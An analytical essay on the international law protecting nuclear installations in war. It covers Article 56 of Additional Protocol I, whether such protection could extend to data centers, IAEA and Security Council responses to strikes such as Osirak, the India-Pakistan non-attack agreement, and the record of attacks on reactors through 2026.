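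The United States also objects to Article 56 itself. Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, said in 1987 that his government neither supported the article nor considered it customary law. In the American view, the ordinary rules are enough. Under those rules, a plant that serves an army can be a military objective, and the commander has to weigh a possible release of radiation against the military gain. *What Is America's Obligation to Avert Targeting Power Reactors*, from NPEC, a Washington research group on nuclear proliferation, quotes a statement in the Pentagon's Law of War Manual that power stations are generally important enough to qualify as military objectives. It also quotes a passage that denied any legal presumption that objects are civilian. The Pentagon dropped that position in 2023 and now requires commanders to presume that an object is civilian unless their information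 shows otherwise.

Britain and France joined the Protocol with reservations, statements that limit what a state accepts. Both declined to guarantee absolute protection to installations that contribute to the enemy's war effort, though they promised to take precautions. Gaudreau notes, in an article on reservations to the two Protocols, that a state can make a reservation only when it signs, ratifies or accedes to a treaty. A state that joined without one therefore cannot add one during a war to weaken a reactor's protection.

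These governments don't dispute that the possible release of radiation sets reactors apart. They disagree with the ICRC about whether that danger should rule out an attack or only weigh heavily against it. Their objections therefore weaken the norm without providing another basis for it.

Customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined, is closer to the American position. *Works and Installations Containing Dangerous Forces (Rule 42)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), part of the ICRC's study of customary law, concludes that armed forces must take "particular care" if they attack one of the listed works or an installation near it, to avoid a release and severe civilian losses. Zeith and Giorgou take this to mean that commanders must account for the unusually high risk when judging proportionality. Under Rule 42, armed forces may still attack a plant that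 has become a military objective, without having to show that an attack is the only way to end the plant's support for the enemy.

The treaty rule for civil wars is stricter than the rule for wars between states. Article 15 of Additional Protocol II, which covers conflicts between a government and organized rebels who control territory, repeats the ban and the release condition but omits the exceptions. A government could not bomb a reactor that powered a rebel radar station, although it might be allowed to if the radar belonged to a neighboring state. The exceptions were probably left out by accident, because the negotiators cut Protocol II drastically at the end of the conference. Article 15 also omits the rule on nearby objectives and the duty to keep military sites away from plants.

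### Dangerous sites that the rule leaves out

Article 56 protects a site only if it is on the list and an attack on it could cause a serious release.

| Site | On the list? | Could an attack cause a release with severe civilian losses? | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating power reactor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closed power plant that still holds spent fuel | Probably | Yes, depending on the fuel's age and storage | Probably |
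| Power reactor not yet fuelled | Arguably | No | No |
| Fuelled research reactor | No | Possibly, if it is large and near a city | No |
| Store of spent fuel away from any power plant | No | Yes | No |
| Enrichment plant | No | Possibly, within a few kilometers | No |
| Refinery or chemical works | No | Yes, at some sites | No |
| Data center | No | No | No |

The danger of a radioactive release explains why every site in the table is there, but it doesn't explain some omissions, such as research reactors and stores of spent fuel. The pools at La Hague, a French plant that reprocesses spent fuel, hold around 10,000 tonnes of it, far more than any single power plant in the country. La Hague is not in the table, and it has never generated electricity for sale.

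The omission of unfuelled reactors fits well with radiation danger as the basis for protection, whether or not a half-built plant counts as a "generating station". Enrichment plants such as Natanz and Fordow fall outside Article 56 because they are not generating stations. The article therefore did not apply to the strikes of June 2025, regardless of which states had ratified it. These sites still have the ordinary protection of civilian objects if they are not military objectives, and many governments claim more for them on grounds other than radiation.

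Critics who find the list too narrow could extend it, as the ICRC recommends for chemical plants and refineries, or cover other sites by national law. Belgium's Commission interministérielle de droit humanitaire (2004), a government body on the law of war, suggested using a 1987 national law on industrial accidents for dangerous installations outside Article 56, and wanted the rules ready before any war. A national law doesn't bind an invader and can only make owners move or reduce hazardous stocks in advance. Extending the international list would mean renegotiating the compromise of the 1970s. Governments that accepted an absolute ban for three kinds of site might ask for a weaker one if the list included their enemies' fuel supply.

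### A data center under Article 56

Article 56 does not list data centers, and it has no category of similar sites to which a court could add them. It urges states to make further agreements, but only for objects that contain dangerous forces. Article 60 is more promising because it lets warring parties agree to keep their forces out of a demilitarized zone, which they could in principle draw around a server campus. The zone would normally have to be free of weapons and of any activity linked to the military effort, so it would suit data centers with no military clients but exclude those shared by military and civilian clients, which most need a special rule.

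Article 56's release condition is a more basic obstacle to protecting data centers than its list of installations. Burning diesel and batteries can injure people nearby, but comparable industrial fires suggest far smaller losses than the negotiators had in mind. A strike could also kill by cutting off a hospital's records or an ambulance dispatch system. Those deaths would matter under proportionality, but Article 56 requires losses to be "consequent" on the release of dangerous forces, and an outage releases none.

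Article 56 treats nuclear plants the same way. Zeith and Giorgou point out that the largest plants supply electricity to millions of households, and that losing it would also affect heating, drinking water and waste treatment. But an attack that blacked out a million homes would not breach Article 56 if it could not release radiation. The negotiators left the loss of an essential service out of the special rule even for reactors, so the rule can't be extended to a site whose destruction would cause harm only through lost services.

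If states extended the article to data centers anyway, the military exception would apply much more often than it does to reactors. Once a power plant's output enters the grid, nobody can say which kilowatt-hour reached the army. But a cloud company bills the defense ministry for particular services, and an army that runs its battle-management software on them gets regular, significant and direct support. The data center's owner would get more protection from the requirement that an attack be the *only feasible way* to end the support. An attacker might have to try a cyberattack or cut the fiber cables first, and if the software can restart in another country, bombing one building wouldn't end the support.

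Extending Article 56 to data centers would not protect nearby military objectives as it does at a reactor, because that protection depends on what the reactor could release. The duty to avoid placing military objectives near a protected site would also work badly, because the army would be using the data center as a customer. It can comply at a reactor by keeping its troops and depots some distance away, but at a data center it would have to run its software somewhere else, which is expensive and may be dangerous during a war.

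### A data center beside a reactor

Article 56 could affect some data centers without being extended, because they stand next to reactors. Companies want to build there because a reactor supplies large amounts of steady power, sometimes without a long wait for a grid connection. In 2024 Amazon paid $650 million for a campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It planned to draw power directly from the plant, but federal regulators refused to let the direct supply grow, and in 2025 Amazon and the plant's owner agreed to route the power through the grid. Also in 2025, the Texas company Fermi America announced a plan for an AI campus with four large reactors beside Pantex, the plant where the United States assembles and dismantles nuclear warheads. That year the US Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centers, including Idaho National Laboratory.

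An example closer to the current fighting is in Russia, where Rosenergoatom, the state company that runs the country's nuclear power plants, operates a data center beside its Kalinin plant, northwest of Moscow. Ukrainian drones were hitting Yandex's data centers in October 2026, so an attack on a data center next to a reactor is a realistic possibility.

An army might run targeting software in a data center that also serves civilian clients, half a kilometer from a running reactor. If the army's use makes the data center a military objective, Article 56 forbids attacking it only if the attack may cause a release from the reactor with severe civilian losses. The protection therefore depends on the weapon. A small, accurate drone that burns out one server hall might not endanger the plant, and the article would then not forbid the strike. Ballistic missiles that sometimes miss by several hundred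 meters could hit the plant, so the article would probably forbid a salvo of them. It would probably also forbid a precise strike if the two sites shared a switchyard, because losing the switchyard could cut off the reactor's outside power.

A neighboring objective loses its protection if it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. A data center running targeting software meets the support test much more easily than a reactor supplying electricity, so the data center could lose its protection while the reactor kept its own. An attacker would still have to take all practical precautions against a release of radioactive material, which would limit the choice of weapons so close to a reactor.

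Zeith and Giorgou argue that a nuclear plant rarely gives direct support to military operations, partly because its electricity is pooled in a grid. A private line from a reactor to a military data center removes that pooling, so an attacker could say that the reactor regularly powers the army's targeting. But the electricity supports a building that in turn supports the operation, which makes it more like power for an arms factory than for a radar station. The attacker could also cut the private line instead of attacking the reactor. The reactor should therefore keep its legal protection, although its owner would be better off not giving attackers this argument.

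The practical danger to the reactor is larger than the legal one. Missiles aimed at the data center can miss and hit the plant, and debris from interceptors can fall on it. A strike can also cut the data center's demand for electricity all at once, and if a private line connects the two, the disturbance reaches the plant. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in Virginia led about sixty data centers to switch to backup power, and the grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand almost simultaneously. Reactors can normally keep running through such a loss or shut down safely, but the same strike may also bring down the lines that power the cooling pumps.

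Operators and air-defense crews would also struggle to tell what an attacker intends. Zeith and Giorgou note that a crew guarding a plant may be unable to distinguish an aircraft attacking the plant from one heading to another target. If that target is a data center next door, the two flight paths are nearly identical. In 2018, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment described a related problem that he called entanglement. He argued that satellites and radars often serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an attack meant to win a conventional battle could look like preparation for a nuclear one. A government could likewise mistake a raid on servers beside its reactor for an attempt to cause a meltdown, and retaliate accordingly.

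Hackers might create similar risks without explosives by switching off a data center's power equipment and disturbing the reactor through the shared connection. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, adopts the customary rule that an attacker must take particular care in cyberattacks on dams, dykes, nuclear power stations and installations near them.

The siting duty in Article 56 is weak. Parties to a conflict "shall endeavour to avoid" placing military objectives near a listed work. The 1973 draft used "immediate vicinity" and the final text has the broader "vicinity", but neither gives a distance. The duty binds states at war, so Amazon cannot breach it by building in Pennsylvania in peacetime, and the United States is not a party to the treaty. A data center is also not a military objective just because it is large and valuable.

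The most likely breach comes later, when a government at war runs military software in a data center beside its own reactor. The army's use turns the building into a military objective, which has much the same effect as placing one there, even if no soldiers or vehicles move. A government that says it did not know which building would run its cloud services has a weak excuse, because cloud customers can usually choose the region where their work runs, and a defense ministry can exclude particular sites in its contract. If the military user is a foreign army and the host country is at peace, the host has no obligation under this paragraph, since it is not a party to the conflict.

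A breach by the defender would not free the attacker from the ban, but it could make the reactor harder to defend. Article 56 allows air defenses at a plant, and forbids attacks on them, if their sole purpose is to protect it. A battery that also guards military servers next to the plant does not meet that condition, so the enemy may be entitled to attack it, subject to the rule against strikes that could cause a release of radiation.

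## Reasons for protecting nuclear sites that do not depend on radiation

Article 56 gives no protection to a research reactor that has never run. Israeli aircraft destroyed one at Osirak, Iraq, on 7 June 1981, and twelve days later the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid in *Resolution 487 (1981)*. The core held no fission products, and the Council gave reasons other than radiation, a word that does not appear in the resolution.

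### Why the Council condemned the bombing of an empty reactor

The Council called the raid a "clear violation of the Charter of the United Nations", which forbids states to use force against one another. Israel claimed self-defense. The Charter argument is strong, but it is not specific to reactors, since the Charter also protects an ordinary factory from a foreign air raid. The argument also helps little once a war is under way and the question is which targets each side will spare.

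The Council also called the attack "a serious threat to the entire IAEA safeguards regime". Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection. Iraq had been a party since 1970 and had accepted inspection of all its nuclear activities, and the IAEA had testified that the safeguards were working there. Israel had not joined the treaty. If a government outside the treaty can bomb a site that inspectors have cleared, other states have less reason to let inspectors in. Distant governments therefore have a reason to object even though no fallout will reach them.

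The third reason was the "inalienable sovereign right" of Iraq and all other states, especially developing countries, to pursue nuclear programs for peaceful purposes. The Council added that Iraq was entitled to redress for the destruction.

Governments also acted on these reasons. According to Mayhew, the IAEA's General Conference, in which all its member states sit, suspended technical assistance to Israel in 1981. A proposal in 1982 to suspend Israel's membership rights fell short of the required two-thirds majority. In 1983 the Conference decided to withhold research contracts and stop buying Israeli equipment unless Israel withdrew its threat to attack again. This is evidence against the claim that nuclear sites are protected mainly because of radiation.

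Governments were inconsistent, which weakens this evidence. From 1984 to 1987 Iraq repeatedly bombed two unfinished power reactors at Bushehr in Iran, and neither the Security Council nor the IAEA condemned it nearly as strongly as they had condemned Israel for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Bushehr had at least as good a claim to be peaceful as Osirak. But Iraq and Iran had been at war since 1980, so the bombing wasn't a fresh breach of the UN Charter, and Iraq had more support at the UN than Israel did. The breach of the Charter and the identity of the attacker probably explain much of the anger over Osirak.

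The response to a later raid fits the safeguards argument better. Few governments protested in 2007 when Israel destroyed al-Kibar, a reactor that Syria had built without telling the inspectors.

### How radiation entered the IAEA's resolutions

In 1983 the IAEA's General Conference declared that states should explicitly prohibit all armed attacks on peaceful nuclear installations. The motive, according to an IAEA draft from that year, was that Protocol I protects nuclear power stations but not other peaceful nuclear sites. In *Protection of Nuclear Installations Devoted to Peaceful Purposes Against Armed Attacks* (1985), the conference's members held that any attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the principles of the Charter, international law and the agency's Statute. Their main reason was that attacks "jeopardize the development and further promotion of the peaceful uses of nuclear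 energy". They mentioned radiation only once, in a clause saying that attacks "raise fears about the radiological safety of present and future nuclear facilities", which seems to reflect more concern for the industry's reputation than for people downwind.

The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 probably explains why the emphasis changed in the IAEA's *Protection of Nuclear Installations Against Armed Attacks*, the draft for a resolution of September 1987. The title no longer includes the phrase "devoted to peaceful purposes", and delegates took up the subject under nuclear safety. They now stressed radioactive releases with grave consequences inside and outside the state attacked, wording that the agency was still using almost unchanged in March 2026. The scope also narrowed, as delegates were convinced of the need to ban attacks on installations "from which such releases could occur", which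 describes Chernobyl but not Osirak.

By 1990 the conference had put all of these reasons into one resolution. Carlson's *Prohibition of military attacks on nuclear facilities* quotes its passage on radioactive releases, then its statements that attacks could jeopardize nuclear energy and that safeguards reliably verify peaceful use. The resolution's title extended the ban to installations "whether under construction or in operation". Radiation can't justify protecting a plant that is still being built, so the conference needed the other reasons for that part of the ban.

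The IAEA's *Prohibition of armed attack or threat of attack against nuclear installations* (2009) repeats the conference's 1985 position and notes that the agency should help with early notification and assistance after a radioactive release. Mayhew says that the destruction of al-Kibar prompted this decision. But it still covers only facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes", so it would probably not have covered al-Kibar, a secret reactor suited to making plutonium for weapons.

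| Text | Peaceful nuclear energy | Credibility of safeguards | Danger of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council, 1981 | A sovereign right | The attack threatens the whole system | Absent |
| IAEA, 1985 | The main reason | Confidence in the system | Fears about safety |
| IAEA, 1987 | Only by recalling the 1985 text | Only by recalling the 1985 text | The main reason |
| IAEA, 1990 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
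| IAEA, 2009 | By recalling earlier texts | By recalling earlier texts | Notification and help afterwards |

Mayhew points out that the IAEA texts are not binding, because General Conference resolutions express political will and do not create law. The UN General Assembly (1990) made the radiation argument more bluntly in December 1989, when it reaffirmed, by 124 votes to 2 with 26 abstentions, that armed attacks of any kind on nuclear facilities are "tantamount to the use of radiological weapons". That description fits an attack that blows open a running reactor, but it fits poorly when the reactor has never held fuel. A draft resolution put to the General Assembly in 1990 also included the peaceful-energy argument that attacks could hold back the development of nuclear power.

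Attempts to write a binding global treaty failed partly because governments couldn't agree which sites to protect. In the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked forum in Geneva where states negotiate arms treaties, Pakistan and most developing countries wanted to cover both civilian and military sites. They feared that a narrower ban would imply permission to bomb everything else. Sweden and the Netherlands worried that a wider ban would protect weapons programs. Carlson reports that one suggested compromise would have covered only sites under IAEA inspection, but states never took the work further.

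Inspections can settle whether a nuclear site is peaceful only while governments believe the inspectors. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. The board did not authorize an attack, but its finding made it harder for Iran to argue that it had complied with safeguards, as Iraq had done successfully in 1981.

### India and Pakistan

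On 31 December 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear sites, without addressing whether the sites were for peaceful use. Neither country belonged to the NPT, and both were moving toward nuclear weapons, so neither could have used the IAEA's reasons to justify protecting all its sites.

The fears behind the India-Pakistan agreement went back to Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) describes intelligence reports reaching Pakistan in the early 1980s that India might bomb its uranium enrichment plant near Islamabad, perhaps with Israeli help. In 1983 Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist, Munir Ahmad Khan, warned his Indian counterpart at a meeting in Vienna that Pakistan would respond by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. Two years later Rajiv Gandhi and Zia-ul-Haq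 publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Officials needed three rounds of talks to turn the promise into a treaty. The main disagreement was over a Pakistani clause on regular contacts, which Pakistan dropped after India objected that it might lead to inspections.

The 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan bans attacks on each other's nuclear installations, whether or not an attack would release radiation (text reproduced in Akhtar and Neog, 2024, *Through the Sands of Time*). It covers power and research reactors, plants for fuel fabrication, enrichment, isotope separation and reprocessing, any other site that holds nuclear fuel, and large stores of radioactive material. It includes military sites and makes no exception for plants that supply an army. The ban applies to "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to," these sites, so on a literal reading,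 a missile that misses an airfield and hits a reactor would not breach it.

Each 1 January, India and Pakistan give each other the latitude and longitude of their nuclear sites. In 2018 they exchanged lists simultaneously, at 10:30 Pakistani time and 11:00 Indian time, according to the *Annual Exchange of Nuclear Installations and Facilities list between Pakistan and India* (2018) from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Neither government publishes its list, and nobody verifies either one. Akhtar and Neog concede that outsiders can't tell whether the lists are complete.

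Mehmood argues that the lists still change what armies do. A commander who wants to hit a listed site needs permission from the political leadership, which slows the decision. He also presumes that both militaries load the coordinates into their weapons systems as places not to hit.

Two rivals can keep such a bargain without any help from bystanders, as a simple condition shows. Let $G$ be what a government gains by destroying an enemy's site, and $L$ what it loses if the enemy destroys a comparable site of its own. Let $p$ be the chance of suffering that loss after attacking, and $q$ the chance of suffering it anyway. Restraint is the better choice if

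$$(p - q)\,L > G$$

Suppose $L$ is 100, $G$ is 30 and $p$ is 0.8. If the enemy would probably hold back when left alone ($q$ = 0.1), an attack gains 30 but raises the expected loss by 70. If the enemy is likely to attack regardless ($q$ = 0.7), an attack raises the expected loss by only 10, so it is worthwhile. A non-attack agreement is useful because it can lower $q$ without lowering $p$. Mehmood makes much the same point when he credits the agreement's survival to a balance between reassurance and deterrent threat.

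Radiation may still have played a part by making $L$ larger. Akhtar and Neog say the purpose of the agreement was to protect civilians from fallout, and Mehmood reports one account in which India feared contamination around Bombay. But the preamble refers to peace, trust and goodwill and does not mention civilians or fallout. Pakistan worried mainly about an enrichment plant, where the danger to neighbors is mostly chemical, and it feared losing its weapons program. Pressure from the Reagan administration, which hoped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, also contributed to the agreement.

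### Whether the agreement has survived

The yearly exchange of lists began in 1992 and has continued through several crises. Officials handed over the lists in January 2002, even though both countries had massed troops on the border after an attack on India's parliament. Akhtar and Neog, writing in 2024, found that no exchange had been missed.

The agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities faced a harder test in May 2025, when the two countries struck each other with missiles and drones for four days. Rumors spread that India had hit Kirana Hills, a site that analysts associate with Pakistan's nuclear weapons. A senior Indian air force officer denied it, and the IAEA said that no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked radiation. The two governments had exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities in January 2025, and they apparently did so again on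 1 January 2026.

Handing over a list is easy, so the exchange alone is weak evidence of restraint. The Indian denial is better evidence, because the officer could have refused to comment or defended the target as military. Even so, something other than the agreement may have protected the site. Toby Dalton, a critic whom Mehmood discusses, thinks that nuclear deterrence keeps the two countries from attacking each other's sites and that satellite images have made the lists obsolete. In May 1998, when both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan threatened massive retaliation if anyone attacked its nuclear installations, which suggests that it wasn't relying on the agreement alone. Dalton's view is hard to refute from the record, since both countries have had some nuclear capability for as long as the agreement has existed. Mehmood replies that the agreement adds procedures against accidents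 and hasty orders, which seems right but is a more modest claim.

### Article 11 of the Pelindaba Treaty

The 1996 Pelindaba Treaty, which makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, contains a similar ban. Under Article 11, each party promises not to attack any nuclear installation in the zone, with conventional weapons or otherwise, and not to help or encourage anyone else to do so. The ban has no exceptions, and its definition of an installation is about as broad as the one India and Pakistan use. The parties also renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards, so the protection is part of the bargain that the Security Council defended in 1981.

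Mayhew notes that no other nuclear-weapon-free zone has a clause like Article 11 and suggests adding one to the others. Article 11 is weak evidence that the bargain restrains anyone. No party has attacked another's reactor, but few of them have nuclear installations and none had an obvious reason to attack one. The article also binds only the treaty's African members, and the air forces most capable of such an attack belong to countries outside Africa.

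### What could carry over to data centers

The UN Charter's ban on the use of force already covers data centers, as it covers everything else on a state's territory. But no treaty declares a right to peaceful computing, as one does for nuclear energy, and no agency verifies what data centers do, as the IAEA does at safeguarded nuclear sites. Bombing a data center therefore wouldn't discredit an inspection system.

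Even if governments wanted to trade inspection of AI data centers for protection, creating an agency to inspect them would be harder than copying the IAEA. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and the results stay valid until somebody moves or processes the material. A data center's operator can switch the same machines from processing tax returns to selecting military targets in minutes, leaving no trace visible from the server hall, so an inspector's certificate of peaceful use could be out of date within hours.

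Reciprocity looks more promising because India and Pakistan never had to prove what their sites were for. Two governments could promise not to strike each other's listed data centers without settling whether the army rents space there, which would avoid the hardest question about dual-use objects. Lists would also give away fewer secrets than they do for enrichment plants, since anyone can use satellite images to find a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts. But they would show an enemy which campuses a government most wants to keep. Critics of the India–Pakistan agreement similarly object that its lists could help an aggressor plan a surprise attack.

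But the condition for restraint is harder to meet for data centers. Bombing an enrichment plant slows a weapons program over years but doesn't help win a current battle. Destroying the servers that run an army's battle management could help win one, so $G$ is larger. $L$ is smaller wherever customers have backups in other countries. It was smaller still for Iran, which has no data centers comparable to those it struck in the Gulf. Russia and Ukraine each have data centers to lose, but each now expects the other to attack whatever it does, so $q$ is close to $p$ and neither gains much by stopping first.

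Ownership also complicates the agreement. The sites in the Emirates belonged to an American company, stood on Emirati land and served customers from many countries. If the host government signed, it could promise to spare the other side's data centers, but it couldn't promise that the American armed forces would spare them.

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, India has repeatedly proposed extending the ban on attacking nuclear sites to civilian and economic targets, and Pakistan has always refused. Pakistan most likely refuses because it has the weaker conventional forces and wants India to fear attacks on Indian cities and industry. Mehmood warns that extending the agreement in a way that weakens deterrence could destroy the agreement. An agreement on data centers would require the weaker of two rivals to give up the same kind of threat, and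 that country might well decide that protection for its own data centers is not enough in return.

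## Whether the danger of radiation has restrained attackers

If the danger of radiation is the main reason for protecting nuclear sites, it should affect which sites armed forces bomb as well as what governments write in treaties. The simplest hypothesis is that if two sites have the same military value, an attacker is less likely to strike the one that could release more radioactive material.

The condition about equal value matters because the sites that attackers most want to destroy usually contain little radioactive material to release. A government trying to stop an enemy from building a bomb attacks enrichment plants and unfinished reactors. A commercial power reactor under inspection is far more dangerous to bomb, but it is a poor route to a weapon. Attackers could therefore appear restrained in a list of attacks even if none of them had thought about radiation.

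Fear of a release could also change an attack without preventing it. An attacker might strike before the reactor is loaded with fuel, or aim at an outlying building instead of the core.

### Attacks since 1980

The table lists the best-known attacks and near misses. Irradiated fuel is fuel that has been in a running reactor and so contains fission products.

| Date | Site | Attacker | Irradiated fuel at the target? | Damage | Release |
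|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 1980 | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Iran | No | Cooling pipes, laboratories | None reported |
| 7 June 1981 | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Israel | No | Reactor destroyed | None reported |
| December 1982 | Koeberg power plant, South Africa | Armed wing of the African National Congress (ANC) | No | Reactor parts, cables | None reported |
| 1984–88 | Bushehr power plant, Iran | Iraq | No | Unfinished reactor buildings | None reported |
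| January–February 1991 | Tuwaitha research center, Iraq | US-led coalition | Yes, in small amounts | Two research reactors | None reported off the site |
| 6 September 2007 | Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | Israel | No | Reactor destroyed | Uranium particles on the site |
| From March 2022 | Zaporizhzhia power plant, Ukraine | Russia seized it; later strikes disputed | Yes | Power lines, outer buildings, a containment | None reported |
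| June 2025 | Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, Iran | Israel, United States | No, mainly uranium | Enrichment and conversion plants | Contamination inside Natanz, no rise outside |
| 17 March 2026 | Bushehr power plant, Iran | Not established | Yes | A structure about 350 meters from the reactor | None |
| 21 March 2026 | Dimona, Israel | Iran | Yes, at the research center | The town, not the center | None |
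| 4 April 2026 | Bushehr power plant, Iran | Not established | Yes | An auxiliary building | None |
| 17 May 2026 | Barakah power plant, UAE | Disputed | Yes | An electrical generator | None |

Five of the six targets before 2022 held no irradiated fuel, which fits the hypothesis that the danger of radiation restrains attackers, but five of the six incidents since then have involved sites that held it. Still, attackers destroyed Osirak and al-Kibar, while at working power plants they have mostly damaged things around the reactors, and nobody has yet dropped a heavy bomb on a running power reactor.

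The older cases are weaker evidence about restraint than they seem, because few wars before 2022 put a working power reactor within an enemy's reach. When Iraq bombed Bushehr in the 1980s, for example, the plant had no running reactor. In 1987 Iran warned that another raid could release radioactive material, but Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, said the material there was no significant hazard to the public.

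The American bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991 is the clearest exception before 2022. It destroyed two research reactors, and since both were under IAEA inspection, the planners knew the reactors held fuel. The larger one produced 5 megawatts of heat, one six-hundredth as much as a 3,000-megawatt power reactor. Iraqi staff moved some irradiated fuel to pits in nearby farmland during the bombing. The raid suggests that American commanders would risk a small release, but it isn't evidence that they would risk one as large as Chernobyl's. A few weeks later Iraq fired missiles toward Israel's much larger reactor at Dimona, and missed.

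In *When Nuclear Plants Become Military Targets* (2025), Henry Sokolski, who runs the research group NPEC, describes two common views of attacks on nuclear plants. Some analysts assume that meltdowns and mass evacuations will follow, and others stress that repeated attacks on reactors have never caused a release. That is true, but most of the reactors attacked contained no fuel.

### Why Israel struck Osirak before it had fuel

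Israel explained its timing in almost exactly the terms of the hypothesis. The day after the raid on Osirak, Menachem Begin's government gave this reason for not waiting:

1. The reactor would start running within a few months.
2. Bombing a running reactor would spread radioactive material over Baghdad, about 20 kilometers away.
3. No Israeli government could do that to the people of Baghdad.
4. Israel therefore had to bomb the reactor before it started, or not at all.

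If Begin meant this, the danger of radiation would have protected Osirak from attack once it started operating, even though he considered the reactor a threat to Israel's survival. But that danger also gave Israel a deadline and left less time for diplomacy. A government that builds a reactor its enemies distrust is most exposed to attack in the months before it loads the fuel.

There are reasons to doubt that radiation mattered as much as Begin said. Israelis were due to vote on 30 June, and he feared that a Labor government would never order the raid. He also gave the explanation afterwards, when it made the bombing look humane. (The Security Council condemned Israel anyway, in Resolution 487.)

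Begin also seems to have overstated the danger to Baghdad. The amount of iodine-131 in a core depends mainly on the reactor's power, because after a few weeks of running, iodine decays about as fast as the reactor makes it. Chernobyl's reactor produced 3,200 megawatts of heat and released about 1,760 PBq of iodine-131, or 60% of what it held, so it contained about 2,900 PBq, or 0.9 PBq per megawatt. At that ratio, Osirak would have held 36 PBq at its design power of 40 megawatts. If 60% had escaped, the release would have been about 22 PBq, less than a fifth of Fukushima's. An analysis for the US Congress in June 1981 found it most unlikely that anyone in Baghdad would have received a lethal dose. A release of that size could still have harmed children in a large city close to the site, so Begin's concern had some basis.

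The raid on al-Kibar in 2007 is better evidence that Israel cared about the timing, because Israel kept silent about the attack and so had no audience to impress. American officials said the next year that the bombs fell before Syria had loaded any uranium fuel. An attacker who cared only about stopping a bomb could have waited longer, because the reactor would have had to run for months before its fuel contained enough plutonium for one, and engineers would then have had to extract it. But al-Kibar stood near the Euphrates, and once the reactor was running, an attack could have contaminated the river. Israel also had other reasons not to wait, since Syria might have discovered that its secret was out and moved air defenses to the site.

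The Koeberg plant, near Cape Town, was also attacked before its reactors held fuel. Rodney Wilkinson, who worked there, smuggled in four mines for the ANC's armed wing and set them to explode on a weekend in December 1982. He has said he wanted to avoid hurting anyone. He aimed to embarrass the apartheid government, and a radioactive cloud over Cape Town would have defeated that aim.

American planning for North Korea shows that concern about radiation can influence how an attack is planned without ruling it out. In 1994 the Pentagon prepared to bomb the reactor at Yongbyon, which had been running for years. William Perry, then defense secretary, and Ashton Carter, one of his officials, later wrote that they had been highly confident they could destroy it without releasing radioactivity into the air. They held back mainly because North Korea might have responded with a war that would devastate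 South Korea.

Darya Dolzikova's *Nuclear Facilities as Targets of Military Attack* (RUSI, 2025) lists other attacks that governments considered but did not carry out. Egypt and the Soviet Union discussed bombing Dimona in the 1960s, and India and Israel planned to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. The scare over the Kahuta plan led to the India-Pakistan agreement. Kahuta mattered greatly to Pakistan's weapons program and bombing it would have released little radioactivity, so it should have been an easy target if the danger of radiation is what restrains attackers. Fear of a Pakistani strike on Indian reactors probably protected Kahuta better than its own contents did.

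### Working reactors under fire

Zaporizhzhia is the main counterexample to the hypothesis. Russian troops shelled their way into the plant in March 2022, when all six reactors held irradiated fuel and some were running. A RUSI press release carried by Wired-GOV in 2023 called this the first time an army had directly attacked and occupied an operating nuclear plant. Since then, shelling has threatened the plant's outside power and cooling water, and drones have damaged a containment building. Mayhew reports that a drone also hit an IAEA vehicle during a staff rotation there in December 2024. The danger of radiation did not stop Russia from taking the plant. It may have affected how Russia fought, since Russia wanted to use the plant and had no reason to wreck it. Dolzikova thinks Moscow intended first to disrupt Ukraine's electricity supply and eventually to take over the plant's output.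 Nobody has measured a major radioactive release, partly because the operators had shut down all six reactors by September 2022. Within a few months, the fuel was cooler and almost free of radioactive iodine.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 put three more sites with working reactors at risk. Iran told the IAEA that a projectile had hit the grounds of the Bushehr plant on the evening of 17 March without damaging the plant or injuring its staff (Pardesi and Dey, *Projectile hits near Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant, no damage or injuries reported*, Reuters). UN Geneva dates what is apparently the same strike to 18 March. On 4 April another projectile landed close to the plant. Business Standard's *Strike near Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant, no radiation spike* reports that a fragment killed a guard and the blast affected a building, but radiation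 did not rise.

Grossi said in July that the IAEA had not observed or confirmed any direct attack on Bushehr, according to Xinhua's *IAEA chief says any attacks on nuclear power plants unacceptable* (2026). Hendrix, in the Diplomatic Courier, calls the reactor's escape fortunate but "beside the point", because repeated fighting close to a plant weakens the norm even if no radiation is released. Still, whoever hit a structure 350 meters from the reactor was probably not aiming at the reactor, because modern guided weapons usually land within about ten meters of their aim point, though a weapon whose guidance fails can easily miss by 350 meters.

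Four days after the March strike on Bushehr, an Iranian missile landed in the Israeli town of Dimona. Iran said it was targeting Dimona in response to a strike on Natanz, which Israel denied carrying out. The Tribune's *No damage to nuclear research centre in Israels Negev* (2026) reports that the IAEA had no indication of damage to the nuclear research center and that countries in the region detected no abnormal radiation. The center lies more than ten kilometers from the town. Iran may have aimed at the town and used its name to threaten the reactor, or it may have aimed at the reactor and an interceptor knocked the missile off course.

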